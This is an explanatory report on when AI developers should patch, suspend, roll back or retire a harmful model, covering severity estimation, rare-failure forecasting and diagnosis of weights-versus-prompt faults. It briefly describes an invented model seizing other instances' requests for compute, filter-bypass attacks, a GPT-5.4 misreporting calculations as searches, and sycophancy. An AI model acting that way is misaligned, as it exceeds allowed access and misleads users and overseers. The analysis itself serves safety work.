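# When to Retire an AI Model Instead of Fixing It: Severity, Reversibility and Patch Robustness

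## What fixing and retiring a model mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, computer code or actions in other software in reply to instructions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on servers they control and sell access through a chat application or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Developers test a model before release, but testing misses some harmful behaviour. Weeks into service, a model may turn out to give dangerous medical advice, or to help with a crime when a user words the request in a certain way. The developer then has to decide what to change and whether to keep serving the model in the meantime. It can keep the model in service with a patch, a change that should stop the known harmful behaviour, or withdraw the model temporarily or permanently.

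*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, gives two reasons why even careful developers will have to choose between fixing a model and retiring it. Testing misses some risks because they appear only when a model interacts with real users, including hostile ones, and with other systems. Other risks arise after release, when somebody finds a way to make an existing model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools.

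### The parts a developer can change

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples and produces a new checkpoint.

Other parts sit around the weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, such as which subjects to avoid. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that borderline requests get through only if they look clearly safe.

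A named product therefore includes more than the model's weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. If Fable 5 misbehaves, the fault may lie in the shared model or in the safeguards around it, and repairing one may not fix a fault in the other.

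### From a prompt edit to deletion

A developer can respond to a harmful behaviour in roughly eight ways. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, by how much each disrupts the model and its users.

| Response | What the developer does | Weights | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Rewrites the system prompt | Unchanged | Continues |
| Safety classifier | Adds or retrains a screen on inputs or outputs | Unchanged | Continues, with some requests blocked |
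| Activation steering | Changes the model's internal signals while it runs | Unchanged | Continues |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of the right behaviour | New checkpoint | Continues |
| Rollback | Replaces the current checkpoint with an earlier one | Earlier checkpoint | Continues on the older version |
| Suspension | Takes the model out of service, with return possible | Kept | Stops for a time |
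| Retirement | Takes the model out of service, with no plan to return it | Usually kept | Stops |
| Deletion | Destroys the stored weights | Gone | Cannot resume |

A prompt edit is quick and easy, but it affects only conversations that use that prompt. Business customers who use the API often write their own system prompts, so editing the chat application's prompt does nothing for them. A classifier covers more conversations. It stops the exchange from outside the model and doesn't change the model's tendency to give the harmful answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

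Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers have found directions in those numbers that go with particular behaviours, such as refusal. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as adding, subtracting or scaling a "steering vector" along such a direction while the model runs. Strengthening the refusal direction makes the model refuse more, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests, so some newer methods apply the vector only when the internal signals match a certain pattern.

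Corrective fine-tuning is the first response in the table that changes the weights. It can be costly, as Canesse and colleagues note, and it may alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, so the developer has to test the new checkpoint broadly. A rollback helps only if the earlier checkpoint lacks the tendency. It avoids new training but loses whatever the later version did better.

Suspension and retirement look the same to a user on the first day, but a developer plans to bring back only a suspended model. Retirement is also routine, so it doesn't by itself show that anything was wrong with the model. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models, and the company retires old ones to make room for new ones. Holding a model back before release is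 not withdrawal, because no public user depends on it yet. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats responses like these as a spectrum from which developers can combine several. For example, a company might suspend a model within the hour, fine-tune it over the following weeks, and bring it back behind a new classifier.

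### Restricting access

The table above sorts responses mainly by what happens to the model. O'Brien and colleagues focus on who may use the model, how much, and for what. Their taxonomy of "deployment corrections" has five groups.

- User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- Access frequency limits. The developer caps the number of prompts, of calls the model makes to other software, of end users, or of applications that run on the model.
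- Capability or feature restrictions. The developer filters outputs, reduces how much text the model can take into account at once, stops customers from fine-tuning the model, limits how far it can act on its own, or tries to train a dangerous capability out of it.
- Use case restrictions. The developer bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model for single purposes, or limits the tools it can reach.
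- Shutdown.

Shutdown comes in four forms. In a full market removal, the developer pulls the current model, and also earlier versions if it cannot tell whether going back to one of them would solve the problem. Powering off cuts electricity to the part of the data centre that hosts the model. Decommissioning erases or physically destroys the model's data and systems. Under a moratorium, the developer may not put the model back into service until an independent review has approved it. A market removal may be a suspension or a retirement, depending on what follows. Decommissioning counts as deletion if it destroys the weights.

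O'Brien and colleagues also borrow cybersecurity's distinction between containment, which limits the spread of an incident, and remediation, which fixes its cause. If a user is working with a model to design a dangerous pathogen, disabling the account is containment, and training the model to stop giving such help is remediation. Remediation takes longer, because the developer has to check that the fault is gone and that the repair has caused no new ones. Most of the restrictions in the taxonomy give the developer time to do this work.

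In their invented case of "Company C", a developer runs out of time to fix its model. Company C has offered Model C through an API for six months, and its filters have so far prevented misuse. Then the weights of a rival's powerful model leak. People use the leaked model to devise attacks on Company C's filters, and Model C begins to give out dangerous information, some of it about biological weapons. The company automatically removes the users it catches, but it cannot fix the weaknesses in its filters fast enough. It considers keeping access open for approved customers and its own outside testers, but decides against this because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts. So it removes all access. It notifies customers with safety-critical uses first, and they switch to less capable systems or human operators.

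Company C then obtains a copy of the leaked model and trains its detection systems against the attacks that model can produce. It tests the result, possibly with outside certification, and restores Model C. In this report's terms, this is a suspension. The case is a thought experiment whose writers chose the facts, so it is not evidence that a real company would act so fast or that its new defences would hold. It is useful for the order of its reasoning, since the company moves to a full withdrawal only after finding that patches arrive too late and that a partial restriction would leak.

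A second invented case ends differently. An instance of "Model D" takes over requests that customers sent to other instances so it can get more computing power for its own task. The developer shuts the model down, cancels planned fine-tuning, and declines to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether they could do the same. Here the fault appears to lie in the model itself, so a rollback might bring the fault back.

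Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for producing toxic messages, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days for making up facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull models that are deeply built into their customers' work.

### Three senses of reversibility

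People debating whether to withdraw a model often appeal to what is "reversible", but the word can describe the harm, the model's tendency to cause it, or the withdrawal.

Some harm can be repaired, as when a company refunds customers its assistant overcharged. But if a user has already received a pathogen design and circulated it widely, containment of that incident has failed, as O'Brien and colleagues put it, and new restrictions can only prevent further incidents.

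A fix may not remove the tendency itself. Adding a classifier or editing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any tendency in the weights remains. Even training may not remove it. O'Brien and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability to produce them.

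A developer that keeps a model's weights can usually reverse its withdrawal. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, three days after release. The US government had imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls, with a new classifier that by Anthropic's account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. The suspension is weak evidence of what a developer would do unprompted, because a government order forced it, but it shows that a company can withdraw a leading model worldwide and restore it within three weeks.

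Retirement can be just as provisional. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to paying subscribers and, by request, on the API. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make past models available again.

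Only deleting a model's weights rules out its later use. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a model has severely dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons, keeping its weights after an emergency shutdown may be unacceptably reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. That argument is strong for such a model. But for an assistant that gives bad medical advice, stored weights that nobody can query do little damage, and they let the developer study what went wrong.

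When a model's harm is permanent but its withdrawal can be reversed, there is a good case for suspending it before investigating. The case is weaker when people depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors, and that in some industries it may lead to deaths. Switching the model back on would not undo these harms.

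### The five questions

The choice between fixing a model and withdrawing it depends mostly on five questions. They are in this order because each answer affects how much the next question matters.

1. How severe, widespread and permanent is the harm? The answer limits how long the developer can leave the model in service while it looks into the rest.
2. Does the tendency lie in the weights or on the surface? A surface-level tendency disappears when the developer changes the prompts, tools or product settings that cause it. The bare checkpoint still shows a tendency in the weights.
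3. How easily can people get past the patch? A robust patch holds against rewordings, new contexts, long conversations and deliberate attacks.
4. How fast can a fix ship? Until it does, the harm continues unless the developer restricts access.
5. Does a tested replacement exist, that is, an earlier or later model to which users can move?

O'Brien and colleagues would set a low threshold for mild responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. Once a model has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, they think the bar for returning it to service should be extremely high. If no sufficiently robust fix exists, they think the developer should look to alternatives such as decommissioning.

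### When the weights are public

A developer can choose between fixing and retiring a model only while it controls access to the model. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

Almost every response in the table fails once people outside the developer have copies of the model. Whoever runs a copy writes its system prompt. Developers can publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools trivial for users to disable and reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A developer can release a corrected checkpoint but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes,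 cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. The developer also has no way to roll back all the existing copies. *Open Technical Problems* cited OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a release that nobody could reverse, at a time when it had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also can no longer observe or trace how people use the model, so it may never learn of a harm that would have prompted a withdrawal.

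A developer can also have partial control over a model. It may share the weights with a partner company that builds them into its own products, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require such partners to carry out the developer's corrections. These contracts don't bind someone who steals the weights. A company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights can still shut down its own service, which protects the users of that service but doesn't stop downloaded copies from running. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to choose between fixing and retiring a model before they release it, while they still hold the only copies.

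## Rating how severe, widespread and permanent the harm is

To rate a harm, a developer has to look at five components.

- Damage per episode. What does one failure cost the person it hurts, in money, health or anything else?
- Failure rate. In what share of uses does the model fail?
- Exposure. How many people use the model, how often, and how vulnerable are they?
- Recovery. Can the victims get back what they lost?
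- Attribution. How much of the harm would have happened without the model?

The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the widest also adds gibberish. A developer that changes its definition halfway through an investigation can make an unchanged model look safer.

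Exposure depends on who is affected as well as how many. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the same content can harm some people much more than others. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions is more dangerous if the user already has psychosis. They want severity ratings to take these differences into account.

They also divide recovery into four stages: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society to its earlier state. Suppose an AI agent leaks a clinic's patient records. The clinic may close the leak within an hour, regain control of the agent and restore its database from a backup, but strangers who read the records will still know the patients' diagnoses.

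### A formula for expected harm

Three of the components combine into a simple estimate:

expected harm per day = uses per day × failure rate × damage per failure

The first two terms give the expected number of failures, and the third converts that number into harm. The table applies the formula to two faults in the same health assistant. The assistant and all the figures are invented.

| | Supplement fault | Drug fault |
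|---|---|---|
| What happens | The assistant recommends a useless supplement, and the user buys it | The assistant misses a dangerous combination of drugs, and the user dies |
| Uses per day | 10 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Failures per day | 10,000 | 0.01, or one every 100 days on average |
| Damage per failure | $10 | $10 million |
| Expected harm per day | $100,000 | $100,000 |

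The totals are equal, but the two faults need different responses. Suppose a fix takes 14 days. By then the supplement fault will have cost users about $1.4 million, all of which the company can refund. The drug fault will probably have hurt nobody, but there is a 13% chance that it will have killed at least one user, which the company cannot reverse.

The faults also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Ten thousand people a day buy the useless supplement, so complaints should arrive quickly. The drug fault has a 74% chance of causing no deaths in a given month, so a month without deaths is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

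The drug fault's total is also much less certain. A developer can measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from a modest sample of conversations, but it can estimate a rate of 1 in a billion only indirectly. If the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate, one user dies every ten days. The total also depends on the $10 million that the table assigns to a death, and another company might choose half or double that figure.

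A developer should keep separate totals for harm it can repair and harm it can't. For permanent harm, it should also work out the chance of at least one case before a fix arrives. If each of the n uses before the fix independently has probability p of causing permanent harm, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula also uses average damage, which can hide a few extreme cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this for one kind of damage, wasted computing resources, by estimating how likely a model is to exceed a given level of consumption. Another weakness is that the formula adds up failures as if they were separate, but a single usable pathogen design could harm millions of people.

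### Estimating failures too rare for a test set

A test with 1,000 typical prompts has a 63% chance of revealing the supplement fault at least once, but only a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the drug fault. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it is infeasible to measure probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion simply by running the model repeatedly. Such failures still matter in a popular product, because at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average.

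For failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare, a developer can replay real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with one OpenAI model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones.

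According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, though the simulation was more useful where rates had changed by at least half. In these experiments, the method could not measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

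Estimating rarer failures requires extrapolation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them on a single try, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries.

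The method of Jones and colleagues has five steps.

1. Collect a few hundred queries like those the model will receive in service.
2. For each query, estimate the "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Researchers can sample many answers, or read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
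4. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of a few patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the tail forms a nearly straight line on such a plot.

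A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the extrapolation. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels. A straight-line extrapolation reduces it by another third for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful behaviour about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

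Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries above a chosen danger level and the chance that at least one query gets a harmful answer. That chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used only 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the worst query, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a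 developer think a model is safe.

Estimates of the chance of at least one harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average. If a developer misjudged the invented drug fault by that much, the true figure could be one death every five days or one every five and a half years. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5.

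Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models receive billions a day. They also assumed that queries after deployment would resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt and users find new applications. A forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Angell and colleagues add that the earlier work relied on hand-crafted proxies for each query's risk, and they find that even a harmless rewording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

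Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a single query is to get a harmful answer by using activation steering to build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often enough to count. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal signals, which developers have but most outside testers of commercial models don't.

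### Distress among users and harm caused by the model

Even a precise count of troubling conversations doesn't show how much harm a model has caused. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
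| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares of users into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, out of 800 million. The third share also comes to 1.2 million, with some overlap between the groups.

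These figures measure distress among users. OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms exist in every human society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will always have some in crisis. Many would have been in crisis even without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The counts also include false alarms, which OpenAI accepts to catch enough of the real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, its false alarms alone would exceed the whole figure for psychosis and mania.

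To estimate harm rather than just distress, a developer also needs to know how often the model responds badly to these users and how often a bad response leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI published only relative changes in the first rate. After an update to GPT-5, the rate of responses that didn't meet its standards fell by 65% in conversations about mental health or suicide and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also reported that the updated model met its standards in 92% of difficult mental health test conversations, up from 27%. But it chose those conversations because models often fail them, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic.

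The missing numbers could change the estimate of harm a hundredfold. If 1% of the 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning received a bad response, and 1 in 1,000 of those users came to harm because of it, the model would harm 12 people a week. If the rates were 10% and 1 in 100, it would harm 1,200. All four rates are invented, but OpenAI's published data don't rule out either result.

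Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users at risk as an example of harm already happening. OpenAI's figures alone can't support that claim, but they don't show that the model is harmless either. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* caution that chatbots can encourage dependency and reinforce harmful thinking in vulnerable people.

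The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can answer this for a single conversation when the harm builds up over many. They suggest grouping cases with a common cause and watching for abnormal changes in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, if crises increased among users who received a new checkpoint and stayed level among similar users on the old one, the developer would have good reason to suspect the new checkpoint.

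AI incident databases can alert a developer to a pattern, but they are not designed to prove causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition, which covers "alleged" harm in which an AI system "is implicated".

A decision about withdrawing a model also needs to consider what its users would turn to instead, which will often be another model. If that one responds worse to people in crisis, withdrawal could increase the harm, even if the original model did cause some of it.

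### Where severity scales disagree

Published scales let a developer compare a harm with thresholds it set before the incident. MIT FutureTech, a research group, uses five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten categories such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. Between 1 and 99 deaths count as "substantial", the third level. The fourth level extends to a million deaths, and the fifth covers anything worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used this scale.

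*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a different scale for AI agents under attack. It runs from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly serious harmful actions). A reversible action that affects only the current user is L2, and an irreversible one is L3. The level rises to L4 if the effect reaches anyone else and to L5 if the agent gains new access rights.

The World Health Organization's scale rates harm to the patient in five classes, from no harm to death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to rate wrong medical decisions that a language model might repeat.

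The table applies the published definitions to four invented episodes.

| Invented episode | MIT FutureTech | *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | WHO classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a user's only copy of a family photo album | Level 1 of 5 | L3 | Not applicable |
| An agent sends a trivial file to a stranger | Level 1 | L4 | Not applicable |
| An agent controlling a user's insulin pump gives a fatal dose | Level 3 | L3 | Death |
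| The same fault kills 200 users | Level 4 | L3 for each | Death for each |

The agent scale ranks the misdirected file above the fatal dose because it measures how far an attack has reached, not how badly anyone is hurt. That makes it a poor guide to whether to withdraw a model, though it may be useful to a security team. The MIT scale rates 200 deaths differently from one, but outside its environmental category it gives little weight to permanence, so the lost photo album counts as negligible.

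Scales can also miss harm that is spread across categories or incidents. Gomez and colleagues rated two real cases: psychological harm from chatbots, and sexualised images that thousands of people made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now includes a category for psychological harm, but it still rates each incident separately, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up across many.

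A developer shouldn't use the level numbers as the damage term in the formula, because level 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as level 2. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that such levels rank harms but don't show that the steps between them are equal. Mylius (2025) notes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the same level in two categories doesn't mean equal harm. He developed a tool that rates incidents with a language model, and his early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of its ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels. A developer should therefore have people check any rating close to a threshold for withdrawal.

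### Weighing permanent harm against benefits

The formula gives a death a finite weight, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Some people accept this trade-off for all harms, while others would rule out certain permanent harms whatever the benefit.

The best argument for weighing everything is that withdrawing a model can also do permanent harm. Suppose that every 100 days the invented health assistant causes one death through the drug fault but saves ten people with heart attacks by persuading them to call an ambulance in time. If the developer withdraws it and users have nothing comparable, nine more people die every 100 days. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, recommends that risk managers consider benefits once they understand the potential harms. This order makes it harder for a popular product's benefits to bias the estimate of its dangers.

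Supporters of fixed limits can reply that the person who dies is usually not among those who benefit, and never agreed to the exchange. They can also point out that if the damage is a pandemic and the failure rate could be wrong by a factor of 20, the formula's result is mostly a guess. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has a related problem, because rating deaths, distress and loss of dignity on one scale involves value judgements, and harms that are easy to count tend to receive more attention.

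They do include something close to a fixed limit. If a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals its weights, or if the developer loses control of it, the case goes to international authorities before anyone has confirmed harm. The rule follows public health practice, in which a single case of smallpox must be reported. They argue that the rule is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. However, the rule only requires reporting the case, not withdrawing the model, so it leaves open whether benefits could justify keeping the model in service.

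People also disagree about who should set the limits. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's view that society, not the company, should decide which harms between everyday harm and human extinction count as severe. The reviewers criticised the company's safety case for lacking a classification of harms and their likelihood. Without a threshold agreed in advance, a developer would have to choose one during an incident, when it has the most to lose from a strict threshold.

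The case for weighing harms against benefits is stronger when the worst outcome is limited and the harms and benefits are of the same kind, as when a health assistant saves some lives but causes some deaths. A fixed limit is easier to defend for a model that could help cause mass deaths, because neither the failure rate nor the damage can be estimated well enough to justify the risk using the formula.

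## Finding out whether the tendency is in the weights or on the surface

After rating a harm, a developer has to find out which part of the product causes it. Deleting a line from the system prompt takes minutes but won't help much if the tendency is in the weights. Retiring the model won't help much either if the harm comes from a search tool that the replacement will also use.

A tendency in the weights can come from pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a vast collection of documents, which produces the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often in several rounds that each produce a new checkpoint. The earlier the tendency began, the more of this training the developer has to redo.

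### Six tests

A developer can narrow down the cause with six tests, starting with the cheapest.

1. Reproduce the failure and estimate its rate. Collect the conversations in which it happened, run them many times with the product's exact settings, and count the failures.
2. Strip the product. Remove the system prompt, the memory (notes the product keeps about a user from earlier conversations), the tools and the filters one at a time, then all together. What remains is the bare checkpoint.
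3. Compare versions. Put the same prompts to the previous checkpoint and to the base model.
4. Try a small corrective fine-tuning on a copy of the model, with a few hundred examples of the right behaviour.
5. Retest the copy in other languages, in long conversations and on agent tasks, where the model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps.
6. Train the copy further on harmless material and test it again. If the behaviour comes back, the repair had only suppressed it.

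The fourth test uses fine-tuning as a probe. A copy that passes is not ready for release, because nobody has yet deliberately tried to break it.

The first test needs enough runs to tell one rate from another. Forty failures in 1,000 runs give a rate of 4.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0% to 5.4%. If a developer sees no failures in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 100 clean runs don't rule out a failure rate of 3%. It also helps to count failures separately for each prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a steady average can hide individual questions on which a model's behaviour changes abruptly.

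In the second test, a developer that removes two parts at once can't tell which one mattered. Removing a filter usually raises the failure rate, because the filter was catching some of the failures. Some filters also pass blocked requests to another model, as Fable 5's do with Claude Opus 4.8, so the developer has to check which model wrote the bad answer.

The base model is a tricky comparison in the third test because it has had no safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tests two small open-weight models on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the version with safety training gave none. For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. It is therefore normal for a base model to help with crimes, and this doesn't show that pretraining went wrong. The comparison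 is more useful for behaviour that post-training may have introduced, such as flattering users or cheating on coding tests.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant sometimes tells users to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The developer runs 1,000 relevant conversations on each of three versions. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Failures in 1,000 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
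|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 40 | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Current checkpoint, bare | 38 | 3.8% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Previous checkpoint, bare | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.9% |

Removing the prompt, memory, tools and filters barely changes the failure rate, and the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance, so the tendency lies in the weights. The previous checkpoint fails about a thirteenth as often, so the last update is the cause and a rollback suffices. At a million such conversations a day, rolling back would cut daily failures from 40,000 to about 3,000. OpenAI used a rollback in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

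The developer should first run the previous checkpoint inside the current product, because that is how it will serve users. The developer should also check that the old rate of 0.3% is tolerable for a harm this serious.

If the bare current checkpoint instead failed only 0.2% of the time, the cause would be on the surface. If the previous checkpoint failed 3.7% of the time, the tendency would be older than the last update, and the developer would have to test earlier checkpoints until it found one without the fault.

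Sometimes the prompt and the weights cause a failure together. In a second invented example, a new line in the system prompt and a new checkpoint were introduced at about the same time.

| | Previous checkpoint | Current checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new line | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| With the new line | 0.4% | 4.0% |

Deleting the line from the prompt cuts the rate to 0.4%, and rolling back the checkpoint has the same effect. A developer that tested only the prompt would therefore conclude that the tendency is on the surface, while one that tested only the checkpoints would conclude that it is in the weights. Either change stops the failures for now, but if the developer keeps the current checkpoint, a business customer may bring the failures back by writing a similar line in its own system prompt. Testing all four combinations of prompt and checkpoint would reveal this problem and takes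 little more work than testing two.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed the surface when its chatbot Grok failed in public. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company paused Grok's replies that evening and published an explanation a few days later. An update to the code around the model had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours.

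xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each one does. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok reinforce whatever users had already started in a thread, including hate speech. The company removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

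This explanation is plausible. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Grok had also had prompt trouble before. In May 2025 xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for the chatbot's sudden preoccupation with "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*

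There are several reasons to doubt that the prompt was the whole cause.

Musk pointed to the weights. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a 12 July post in which he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better. His account is hard to reconcile with a fault that deleting three lines would fix, though a social media post is not a test result.

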